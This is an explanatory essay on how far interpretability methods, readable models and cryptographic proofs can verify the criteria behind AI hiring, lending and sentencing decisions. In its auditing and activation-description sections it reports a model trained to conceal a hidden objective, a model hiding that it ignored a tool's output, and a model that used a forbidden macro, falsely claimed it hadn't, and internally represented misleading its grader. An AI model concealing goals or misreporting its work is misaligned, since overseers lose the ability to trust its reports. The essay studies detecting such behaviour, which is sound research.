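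Here v is the original list of activations, u is the direction (scaled to length 1), v·u is v's position along that direction, and b is the midpoint. In the two-number example, u is (1, 0) and b is 3, so activations of (4.6, 7) become (3, 7). The second number, which might carry information about the applicant's skills, stays the same. The researchers made this edit at every layer and for every word. They had first tried setting the position to zero, but this left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

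The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point in most tests and less than 2.5 points in all of them. It also reduced the gap when résumés suggested race through a college instead of a name. Without the edit, models favored candidates in the alumni network of Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown or Emory. Because the researchers had built the edit from other data about race, its effect here suggests that the models were probably responding at least partly to race, though the colleges also differ in other ways, such as prestige.

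A company can therefore find and reduce an influence that does not appear in a model's explanations. The result is good evidence that the models' representations of race and gender affected their decisions, but the edit also had other effects. The table shows how the edit changed the share of candidates accepted in the realistic setting and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Model | Accepted before | Accepted after | Fall in MMLU score (points) |
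|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.7% | 32.9% | 0.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 79.6% | 79.3% | 0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 83.1% | 86.7% | 1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 53.5% | 67.0% | 3.7 |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias. That doesn't seem to fully explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate. If the model had a 12-point gap between two equal-sized groups, raising the lower group's rate to match the higher one would increase overall acceptance by 6 points, or by 12 if the gaps for race and gender were both that large. The edit probably also changed some other aspect of how the model judged candidates.

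An employer would need to repeat these tests on its own system. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt to remove race from two smaller models, which cut the bias by only about half and didn't work well on new prompts. Their own study covered only two racial groups and two genders, and left out detailed job descriptions. The edit requires access to the model's activations, so an employer that can access GPT-4o only through OpenAI's service can't use it.

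Even a successful edit wouldn't justify the statement "our model does not use race." With a gap of 2.5 percentage points, one group would still get 25 more interviews per 1,000 candidates than the other. The method also removes only information along the chosen directions.

### Splitting activations into named parts

Karvonen and Marks already knew they were looking for race and gender. Sparse autoencoders are meant to help researchers find features they haven't thought of. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so researchers can't just examine a network's neurons one by one.

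A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each list of activations as a sum of a few of them. For example, it might approximate (7, 4) as 3 × (2, 1) plus 1 × (1, 0), which adds up to (7, 3) and leaves an error of (0, 1). Training adjusts the autoencoder to keep the error small and use few directions at a time. Researchers then read the texts that activate each direction most strongly and give it a name, such as "legal language." They call these named directions features.

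In 2024, Marks, Rager and colleagues used such features to remove a shortcut from an occupation classifier. They had trained it to distinguish nurses from professors by their biographies, using data in which all the nurses were women and all the professors were men. As with the license and the college, the data couldn't determine whether the classifier should use gender or occupation, and it relied heavily on gender. A person looked through the internal features that influenced the classifier and switched off those that seemed to concern gender. The classifier then did much better on biographies where gender didn't predict occupation. The researchers made the correction without using such biographies, though someone had to recognize which features were irrelevant to the task.

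In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported less encouraging results from trying to detect harmful requests using a language model's activations. Probes that used sparse autoencoder features did worse on unfamiliar kinds of data than ordinary probes that used the full activations. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The features may have left out some information that the ordinary probes used. If so, a developer who reads only the named features could miss a criterion that is present in the activations.

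### How a model adds 36 and 59

An attribution graph shows how features might combine to produce an output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first train a substitute for part of the model. The substitute uses features like those of a sparse autoencoder to imitate what the model's neurons do. For each prompt, they add corrections, called error nodes, so that the substitute's output exactly matches the original's. They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones and discard the weaker connections.

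An earlier feature's contribution to a later one is its activity multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. Suppose two features with activities of 4 and 2 feed into a later one through connections of 0.5 and −0.25, so they contribute 2 and −0.5. If an error node contributes another 0.7, the total is 2.2, and the graph doesn't show what produced the 0.7.

Lindsey and colleagues used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59. The graph contained two main routes. One estimated the size of the answer by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

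When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it gave the schoolbook method: "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens." They also computed a graph for the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but learned to add in a different way.

The model's explanation was partly right, because one route did combine the 6 and the 9. The graph doesn't include the carried 1 or a separate addition of the tens. But attribution graphs leave out much of what a model does, so the model could have done some carrying that the graph missed. The absence of these steps is therefore weaker evidence than the positive finding about the two routes.

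### Feature names are hypotheses

The researchers tested the features for addition unusually thoroughly, plotting when each was active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. But the feature for "6 + 9" was also active in text with no visible arithmetic, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model was about to write the year of publication. Journals often publish one volume a year, and counting back from volume 36 in 1995 puts "volume 0" in 1959. To predict the year, the model needed the last digit of 1959 + 36, which is 5.

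A researcher who had seen only the citations might have named the feature "publication years." That name would have fitted the examples but would not have predicted that the feature is also active in ordinary sums. To check the arithmetic interpretation, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9. The model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998, as they expected.

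A name is therefore a hypothesis about when a feature will be active and what changing it will do. Ameisen and colleagues warn that their names are typically much too coarse to account for a feature's exact pattern of activity. Suppose a feature in a résumé screener is active for descriptions of managing teams, and a developer names it "leadership." The feature might instead respond to confident verbs like "directed" and "drove." The developer could test this by rewriting the same experience in plainer language and checking whether the feature stays active. Without such a test, a developer who discloses that the model evaluates leadership would be reporting a guess.

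### How much do attribution graphs explain?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A lender must give reasons for every refusal, so a method that explains one decision in four would not be enough.

Reconstruction error is one cause of these failures. Ameisen and colleagues tested substitutes for a small 18-layer language model on prompts where the original predicted the next word correctly but not very confidently. Before the corrections for individual prompts, the largest substitute predicted the same word as the original for only 50% of these prompts. For some unusual prompts, such as a request with scrambled spelling, almost all the important nodes were error nodes.

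The original graphs also treated the model's attention, the process that moves information between words, as fixed. When a model chose answer B to a question about the end of World War II, the graph showed that B was next to the correct answer, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. If a model chose between applicants A and B, a similar graph might explain why the model wrote "B" but not why it preferred that person. A later article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability research series, adds attention to the graphs but notes that many questions remain.

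Where the graphs work, they can reveal an unstated step in a decision. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and other symptoms, and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what else a doctor should ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy, but the graph contained features for it. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of a gallbladder problem, which the model had also represented. This is evidence that preeclampsia mattered to the original answer. In a similar case about chest pain, the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model was really comparing the possible diagnoses.

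Outside researchers can check some of this work. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring models' internals, researchers from five organizations, including Anthropic, EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended the research on attribution graphs.

### Several mechanisms can fit the same network

Better graphs might not identify a single true mechanism. Méloux and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to examine exhaustively. They trained one to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both," or as "A without B, or B without A." The two methods have different intermediate steps but always give the same answer.

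The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in it, meaning parts of the network that can produce the correct answers when everything else is removed. For each circuit, they found an average of about 536 ways to interpret its neurons as logical steps that matched the neurons' activity. That makes 45,543 explanations, most of them incompatible with each other.

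They also started from a proposed method and searched for it in the network using interchange interventions, which copy an internal value from one input's calculation into another's. If the network carries out the method, the copied value should change the network's answer in the way the method predicts. They tested only two candidate methods and found 159 ways to match a method's steps perfectly to the network, including at least one for each method.

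The number of explanations tended to grow with network size and to fall when the network had to learn several tasks at once. These are toy networks, and a language model trained on many tasks might have fewer equivalent explanations. But Méloux and colleagues reasonably argue that anyone who believes the problem disappears in larger models should show why. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

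Circuits in language models are unstable too. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to six published circuits and found that those discovered in trained models met the criteria for a good circuit to varying degrees. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrasing the prompts that define a behavior can substantially change the circuit researchers find.

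*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) identifies a more general problem with testing whether a network follows a proposed method. Such tests need a formula that translates the network's activations into the method's steps. The paper proves that if the formula can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any method. It reports perfect matches even in language models with random weights, which had learned nothing and couldn't complete the test sentences, such as "Ann and Bob went to the shop, and Bob gave the bag to."

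Allowing only linear formulas, which only add up weighted numbers, avoids this result, but it assumes that models store information in that form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case in which a large pretrained language model uses a variable that it stores nonlinearly, though researchers have found such cases in small networks. The assumption is therefore reasonable for now, but a company that relied on it to certify that a feature is absent would be assuming part of what it needs to prove.

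These results weaken claims about inputs less than claims about internal steps. In all 45,543 explanations of the XOR network, both inputs matter, because the explanations describe the same outputs. The ambiguity matters more if a lender claims that its model first estimates an applicant's ability to repay and then bases its decision on that estimate. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it helps people predict or control the model's behavior.

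### Auditing models for hidden objectives

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could find an objective that a model concealed. As Lindsey and colleagues describe, the model learned about certain biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, from invented documents. Further training taught it to act on many of these biases and to keep its motivation secret. Four teams investigated the model without being told its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not.

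Lindsey and colleagues later examined a model of this kind. They found a feature associated with the invented research on reward-model biases. It was active in all 100 test prompts formatted as conversations, but in only 1 of 100 when they removed the formatting. The model had also started ending its poems with a rhyme about the poem itself. This matched one of the biases, although nobody had directly trained the model to do it. Suppressing the bias-related features lowered the probability of the rhyme from about 48% to 12%.

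When asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, the model answered "chocolate." Suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables," so they contributed to the original answer. But according to the graph, other features, active for recipes in general, promoted chocolate more strongly. An auditor who reported that the model suggested chocolate because of the supposed bias would have identified a real cause but omitted a larger one.

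Researchers have since built more tests of this kind. *AuditBench* (2026) evaluates auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviors, and its instructions for producing training examples call for removing even indirect hints of the behavior. Such models are useful because their makers know which behaviors are hidden, whereas nobody has a list of the criteria a commercial hiring model learned.

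### Translating activations into words

Some auditors now use a model to describe another model's activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that trained researchers have to interpret the outputs of earlier tools. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one language model to turn a list of activations into a short text and another to reconstruct the activations from that text. The text should contain more of the original information when the reconstruction is better. The reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

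The descriptions can still be false. When the original model was reading about Korean history, the description named a historical source that didn't appear in the passage. Descriptions were more reliable about general themes than about specific details, and claims that recurred over several words were more likely to be true. The describing model might also add its own inferences. It could find signs of a women's college in the activations and write "female applicant" even if the original model never made that inference.

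Anthropic used these descriptions in checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model had to do a calculation with a code tool, which researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had calculated the answer itself before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. Saying that the answer came from the tool would have been false, even though the record showed that the model had used it.

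In another case, early versions of the model sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The descriptions repeatedly referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the reply began, so the researchers looked for faulty training data and found translated prompts paired with untranslated answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the descriptions mainly as a source of hypotheses to check by other means.

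Anthropic has also published such evidence in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. In one task, the model was told not to use macros, a kind of automated script, but it used one and added a line saying that it hadn't. Descriptions of its activations referred to misleading the grader, which its written output didn't mention. This evidence covers particular incidents and doesn't list what the model generally evaluates.

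Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the hidden-objective test to an AI auditor. Given the descriptions, it could identify the objective without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. But the result depended on which layer the researchers examined. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models, the idea that connected them. An auditor who looked only there could have wrongly concluded that the model didn't represent that idea.

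### Can internal evidence show that nothing else matters?

The best evidence that a feature matters comes from changing the model's internals and measuring how the output changes. The Texas, preeclampsia and reward-model experiments did this for particular prompts, and Karvonen and Marks did it for a set of hiring decisions. A developer could truthfully report any of these results along with the inputs tested and the size of the change. A probe or a named feature alone wouldn't support the claim that the feature matters.

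The closest researchers can come to showing that nothing else matters is to keep one circuit and remove the rest of the network. If the outputs stay the same, the rest wasn't necessary for those inputs, but it may still have contributed. In the XOR network, each of the 85 circuits could produce every answer without the others, so a researcher who found only one might wrongly conclude that the network used nothing else. A researcher could make the same mistake with a hiring model if one circuit evaluates experience, another evaluates writing style, and either alone can produce the same decisions on the résumés tested.

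Removing everything outside a circuit also shows only what happens on the inputs tested. A feature that is inactive for those résumés could determine the result for the next one. To rule this out, a researcher would need to test every possible input or prove something about all of them. Testing them all is easy for XOR, which has four possible inputs, but impossible for a language model that reads whole résumés.

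## Would a simpler model make the statement true?

A lender whose model is a short, readable formula can prove claims about how it scores every possible application. The formula shows which inputs change the score and by how much, and an input that isn't in it has no direct effect. For tables of numbers, such models are often as accurate as more complex ones, or nearly so. But the formula doesn't show what its inputs stand for, and with text or images another model usually has to produce those inputs first.

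### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that companies should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining complex ones afterward. An explanation of a complex model is often a simpler model that imitates it. If the simpler model imitated the original perfectly, the company could use it instead. If it agrees with the original for 90% of people, it is wrong about what the original does for the other 10%.

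An imitation can also match the original's outputs while using different inputs. US courts use a proprietary tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a formula that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that the tool depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history, and that ProPublica's simple formula may have failed to capture how COMPAS uses those inputs.

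COMPAS has more than 130 inputs. CORELS, a program Rudin helped develop, used Florida records to produce a model with only three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates in Broward County were similar to those of COMPAS. Anyone who reads these rules can see that they ignore the seriousness of the current charge. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores it too, but many judges may not know that.

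### Reading the reasons from a scorecard

Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 70 points on this scorecard:

| Input | Best band | Middle band | Worst band | One applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts as a share of income | Under 30%: 40 | 30% to 50%: 25 | Over 50%: 5 | 55%: 5 |
| Late payments in two years | None: 35 | One: 20 | Two or more: 0 | None: 35 |
| Length of credit history | Over 10 years: 25 | 3 to 10 years: 15 | Under 3 years: 5 | 6 years: 15 |

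The applicant scores 55, so the lender refuses the loan. Compared with the best bands, the applicant lost 35 points on debts and 10 on credit history. Debts of 45% of income would have raised the score to 75, but a longer credit history alone would have raised it only to 65. Both comparisons support the reason "your debts exceed half your income," which the lender can find without an attribution method.

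Software can learn the points from data. RiskSLIM, another program from Rudin's group, searches for whole-number points from −10 to 10 that predict well, with a penalty for each input used. One of its scorecards predicts arrest within three years of release from prior arrests and age. People aged 18 to 24 get one point, for example, and people aged 40 or over lose one. A total of s points means a risk of 1 / (1 + e^(1 − s)), which is 27% for zero points, 50% for one and 73% for two.

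### Additive models and monotonic constraints

A generalized additive model uses curves instead of bands:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here b is a constant, and each f is a curve that depends on one input, so a developer can plot it. Suppose the score is the log-odds of default and b is −2. The curves add 1.2 for debts of 55%, −0.5 for no late payments and 0.1 for six years of credit history. The total is −1.2, which means a 23% risk of default. Debts raised the risk most.

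In such a model, debts of 55% add 1.2 for everyone, even if high debts are really more dangerous for people with short credit histories. Some versions therefore add terms for pairs of inputs, which a developer can plot as maps. But Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the maps these models learn are often too irregular for practitioners to interpret or check against what they know. Koike's alternative restricts each map to a simple shape. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as the versions with unrestricted pairs.

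A developer can also impose a monotonic constraint, such as a guarantee that higher income never lowers a score. In a scorecard, the points for income must then rise or stay level from each band to the next. In an additive model, the income curve must never slope downward. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* describes how developers can impose such constraints on large collections of decision trees too. A lender can then truthfully make this guarantee about a model too complex to read in full, and the guarantee will hold even for applications unlike any in the training data.

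The guarantee covers only applications that are identical except for income. Someone who moves to a better-paid job has also spent less time in their current job, so their score could still fall. The guarantee also doesn't show that the model uses income, because a flat curve satisfies it too.

### What the formula doesn't show

A lender using a scorecard can truthfully list every input and the points for each. But weight can still shift between correlated inputs, as it did between the license and the college, and a postcode can still be a proxy for race.

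An input may also come from a model that nobody can read. FinRegLab notes that readable models commonly use features that an algorithm has calculated from other data. For example, an employer's scorecard might give up to 50 points for a "communication score" that a neural network calculates from a video interview. The employer would know exactly how the score affects the total, but would have to investigate the network to find out what the score measures.

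A company can also keep a simple formula secret. Rudin infers from COMPAS's documentation that people could read the model if its owner published it. If that is right, the developer could describe the formula truthfully, but defendants cannot check the description while the formula is secret.

### Did the data require this factor?

Rudin suggests that accurate simple models often exist because, when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. Researchers call such a collection a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. *Machine Learning and Radiogenomics* gives the example of five genetic models for breast cancer, four of which largely agreed on patients' prognoses despite having very different inputs.

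The same variety weakens any claim that a lender or court had to use a particular factor. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure how much a model relies on an input by giving each person another person's value for it:

model reliance = error with the values switched / original error

If the error rises from 0.20 to 0.30, the reliance is 1.5. A value of 1 means switching made no difference. Fisher and colleagues then look for the lowest and highest reliance among all models of a chosen type whose error is within a set margin of a reference model's. They call this range model class reliance.

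They applied it to records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County. The models predicted each defendant's COMPAS score for violent reoffending, not whether the person was arrested again. The margin was about 10% of the reference model's error.

| Inputs switched together | Lowest reliance | Highest reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| Age, prior offenses and whether the charge was a felony | 1.77 | 3.61 |

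Every model in the set relied on the second group of inputs, so it is fair to say this type of model needed them to predict COMPAS scores this well. But at least one model did not rely on race and sex, while others could rely on them so much that switching their values would raise the error by as much as 56%. The developer of a model that relies on race and sex could truthfully say "our model uses race and sex," but it would be false to add "because the data required it."

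*Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* reports a similar result for models that do predict rearrest. Race was important in the best model, but its average importance across 350 nearly optimal models was not significant.

A wide range can also mean that two inputs carry much of the same information. Fisher and colleagues give the example of predicting promotions from age and wealth, which tend to rise together. To measure what only wealth contributes, a tester can swap the wealth values of people of the same age. This is harder with many inputs because few people match on all the others.

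### How much accuracy does a readable model cost?

In credit, the best-known evidence comes from a 2018 competition in which the scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models performed as well as the others, and an additive model from Rudin's team won a prize. In criminal justice, the three-rule model matched COMPAS, but that alone is weak evidence about complex machine learning because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin also cites studies in which standard and readable machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

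A readable model can also help developers find errors in their data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different methods performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results, correcting the data and retraining improved performance more.

Other comparisons find that simpler models are less accurate. *XNNTab* (2025) compared methods on seven datasets using an accuracy measure called F1, which has a maximum of 1. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, beat the better of logistic regression and a single tree by 0.015 on two datasets but by 0.19 on another. The comparison did not include additive models with flexible curves, which might have narrowed the gap. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many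 inputs, but remain competitive on tables of data, particularly small ones.

A company may need to try several readable methods before concluding that they don't work. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 such methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking among them for yes-or-no predictions. They also cite Kruschel and colleagues' study of additive models as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and readability.

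Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require companies that use a black box to report how accurate readable models were on the same task. This seems easier to enforce, since a regulator wouldn't have to prove that an equally accurate readable model exists. It would also show how much accuracy the company gets from the more complex model. A gain of one percentage point means 1,000 fewer errors in 100,000 decisions, which might or might not justify giving everyone less reliable reasons for the decisions.

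### Named concepts can carry unnamed information

For images, a scorecard with points for individual pixels would be useless. One alternative is a concept bottleneck model. A neural network estimates a value for each concept on a named list, and a second part, often a simple formula, calculates the output from those values. A bird classifier might estimate 0.9 for "black wings" and 0.1 for "striped," then use these numbers to identify the species. If an expert corrects one of the estimates, the prediction should change accordingly.

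The numbers can carry more information than their names describe, a problem called leakage. Suppose the network gives black wings a value of 0.95 for one species and 0.85 for another. Both values correctly indicate black wings, but the formula can use the difference to distinguish the species. Training encourages this because it rewards correct final answers as well as correct concepts.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated leakage with two artificial concepts and a task whose answer was "yes" if either concept was present. The model's value for the first concept also revealed the second concept and the final answer, especially when training put little weight on predicting the concepts correctly.

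Parisini and colleagues also describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumor grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the network may encode information about spread in the number for tumor grade. A doctor who corrected the grade would then unknowingly change that information too. The developer's statement that the model uses tumor grade would be true but would omit information that could decide the treatment.

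*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the images, so a model that uses only these labels to choose among ten possible answers should be right only 10% of the time. An existing model that gets its concepts without human labels leaked strongly, but the paper's new model showed no sign of leakage.

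Developers can prevent this kind of leakage by training the two parts separately and rounding each concept to "yes" or "no" before the second part sees it. This may reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that incomplete lists are normal, so some leakage is often necessary. For example, a model without leakage can't identify reptiles well if "scales" isn't on the list. The paper also shows that a model with leakage can still respond well to experts' corrections if its training prepares it for them. This is a good argument for using such models, but it doesn't justify presenting the named concepts as a complete list of criteria.

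Even without leakage, the network may detect "black wings" by a shortcut, such as the background that usually appears with them, and rounding the answer to "yes" would not reveal the shortcut.

### Readable models for text

Several recent projects use a language model to turn text into inputs for a scorecard. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write ten yes-or-no questions and answer them for each example. A logistic regression then learned a weight for each answer. The software repeatedly replaced unhelpful questions and kept the new set if accuracy improved.

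| Task | Ten questions and a formula | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| News topics | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Emotions in online comments | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| Credit risk | 69.0% | 50.7% |

On credit risk, the language model alone did little better than chance and called 77% to 85% of borrowers risky. The researchers had converted the credit data from a table to text, and they did not compare their method with an ordinary scorecard built from that table. The result therefore doesn't show that a lender needs a language model.

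*Rule Forest* (2025) similarly has a language model write many yes-or-no questions about financial text, and gives every answer an equal vote. An employer could use either method to screen résumés and state exactly how much each answer counted. But the employer would still have to test what in a résumé the language model responded to when it answered a question such as "Does the applicant show leadership?"

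Whether the statement is true also depends on which model makes the decision. *J-Miner* (2026) derives scorecards with 16 variables from language models that classify text. In one for detecting spam, words such as "click" and "cash" add points. A company that makes its decisions with the scorecard can state the criteria exactly, but if it keeps using the language model, the scorecard only imitates that model and Rudin's objection applies.

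Other researchers build named concepts into the language model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which was trained with a library of more than 33,000 concepts. The model's score for each possible word is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

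Contributions that add up exactly to a score may not fully explain it. Suppose named concepts contribute 3 to a word's score, unnamed concepts 2 and the remainder 1. Madsen and colleagues' measure would attribute 5/6 of the score to concepts, although only half comes from concepts with names. The named part of the explanation may also be too long to use. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) found that predictions in large models of this kind depend on a small fraction of their concepts, but that fraction is still about 500 concepts, too many for a person to inspect easily.

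## Which claims about a model's criteria can be tested or proved?

A lender that uses a scorecard can take its claims about criteria directly from the formula, but a company that uses a neural network or a language model needs separate evidence for each claim, and broader claims are harder to support. The company can establish which inputs the model receives and measure how often a particular change to them alters decisions. For a large model that reads text directly, no current method can prove that the model uses only the stated criteria, because that claim covers every feature the text could contain, including ones nobody has named.

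The table runs from the easiest claim to the hardest.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What an auditor has to see |
|---|---|---|
| The listed inputs are complete | A trace of everything that reaches the model | Code, prompts and logs |
| An excluded input can't affect the output directly | The structure of the program | Code that prepares the inputs |
| A specified change alters few decisions | Paired tests on randomly chosen cases | Outputs, and a sample of real cases |
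| A property holds for every input in a region | A formal proof | Weights |
| A named mechanism accounts for the behavior | Interventions, or a proof built on the mechanism | Weights and activations |
| The model uses only the stated criteria | A design that blocks everything else | The whole design, including whatever measures the criteria |

### What reached the model?

For a model that reads a table, a complete list of inputs is a list of the table's columns. A language model's inputs include the user's text, a system prompt (instructions that the company adds before that text), and sometimes retrieved documents and earlier messages. If a vendor lists "résumé and job description" as the inputs, but the system prompt includes the line "This client prefers candidates from large firms," the list is incomplete, whatever the model learned in training.

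A borderline applicant's result could even depend slightly on who else applied at that moment. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that the rounded arithmetic of ordinary language models gives different results depending on how many requests a server processes together, and that one changed word can change every later word.

Developers can more easily show that an excluded input has no direct effect. If the program never receives an applicant's race, changing only the race on file can't change the score, so no test is needed. The claim fails if an earlier step used the excluded data, as when a vendor deletes age but keeps a "years until retirement" column calculated from it. The claim also doesn't rule out proxies, so the lender that scored people by postcode alone could truthfully make it.

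### Proving which model produced an output

An employer that rents a model over the internet can't see what the provider runs. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money unnoticed, such as switching to a smaller model when demand is high, dropping part of a long text, or changing the hidden prompt.

Cryptography can rule out some of these. The provider first publishes a commitment, which is a short string calculated from the weights. The provider can't later match this string to different weights. With each output, it supplies a proof that the committed weights produce that output from the given input. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the person who checks it learns nothing else about the weights.

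Such proofs have recently become practical for large models. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the earlier system zkLLM needed 388 seconds for one run of a model with 7 billion weights. Solberg's system handles a model with 32 billion weights and a text of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for about six cents. Per weight and token, this is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM. Solberg also describes Anthropic's FlashProve, which handles a model with 400 billion weights and hides the weights. Sable doesn't hide them, so it suits models whose weights are public.

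Sable proves that a particular whole-number version of the model produced the reply, bit for bit. That version and the original pick the same next token at only 86.3% of positions, so the proof applies to a company's decisions only if the company makes them with the whole-number version.

Song's system checks the ordinary arithmetic instead, by testing randomly chosen pieces of the calculation. At its default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. That is a serious gap for hiring, where a single word such as "reject" may be all that matters. Lowering the tolerance to a tenth means proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation. The prompt also stays hidden, so an applicant could confirm that the provider used the prompt it committed to, but couldn't check whether that prompt contains a criterion missing from the notice.

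*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to explanations. A bank could make a decision with one model and explain it with another, or keep rerunning the attribution method LIME until the reasons look harmless. ExpProof proves that the committed model made the decision and that LIME ran on that model as specified, with neither side controlling the random draw of altered copies of the application. For networks with two layers of 16 units, a proof for standard LIME took at most about a minute and a half to produce and 0.12 seconds to check.

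The proof shows that the bank calculated the explanation correctly, but not that the explanation is faithful. If LIME's copies are too similar to the applicant to reveal the effect of high debts, ExpProof will certify an explanation that leaves out debts. Yadav and colleagues add that a bank could train the committed model to make biased decisions with innocent-looking explanations, and they suggest proofs of training as the remedy. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tests such proofs on language models with up to 13 billion weights. But a proof that a developer followed its stated procedure wouldn't reveal what the model learned. For example, the pneumonia models learned to recognize hospitals from data that their developers had described openly.

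### Testing one change on many cases

To measure the effect of a specified change, an auditor can draw real cases at random, make the change in a copy of each, and count the decisions that differ. Suppose the auditor draws 3,000 of last year's loan applications and changes the stated religion, and no decision changes. The true rate could still be above zero. If the change altered a share p of all decisions, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 pairs would be

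(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

The probability of finding no changed decisions in 3,000 pairs falls to 5% when the true rate of changed decisions, p, is 0.0998%. The auditor can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that this change alters at most about 0.1% of decisions in this population. When no decisions change, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of pairs. One changed decision in 3,000 would raise the bound to 0.16%, and ten would raise it to 0.56%.

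A bound of 0.1% still allows 1,000 altered decisions in a million, and they may all affect the same kind of person. Suppose the model penalizes a religion only when the application also mentions a certain club, which 1 applicant in 10,000 does. The chance that nobody in the sample mentions the club is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%. The auditor's bound would be correct, since 0.01% is less than 0.1%, but religion could decide the outcome for every applicant who mentions the club. The auditor would need about 30,000 applications to have a 95% chance of including one such applicant.

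The bound is also weaker for subgroups. If 150 of the 3,000 applicants are farmers and none of the decisions about them change, the bound for farmers is 2%.

Testing many changes weakens the evidence too. If an auditor tests 20 changes separately at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can be as high as 64%. To be 95% confident in all 20 bounds, the auditor can calculate each one at 99.75% confidence. If the output changes in none of 3,000 pairs, this doubles the bound from 0.1% to 0.2%.

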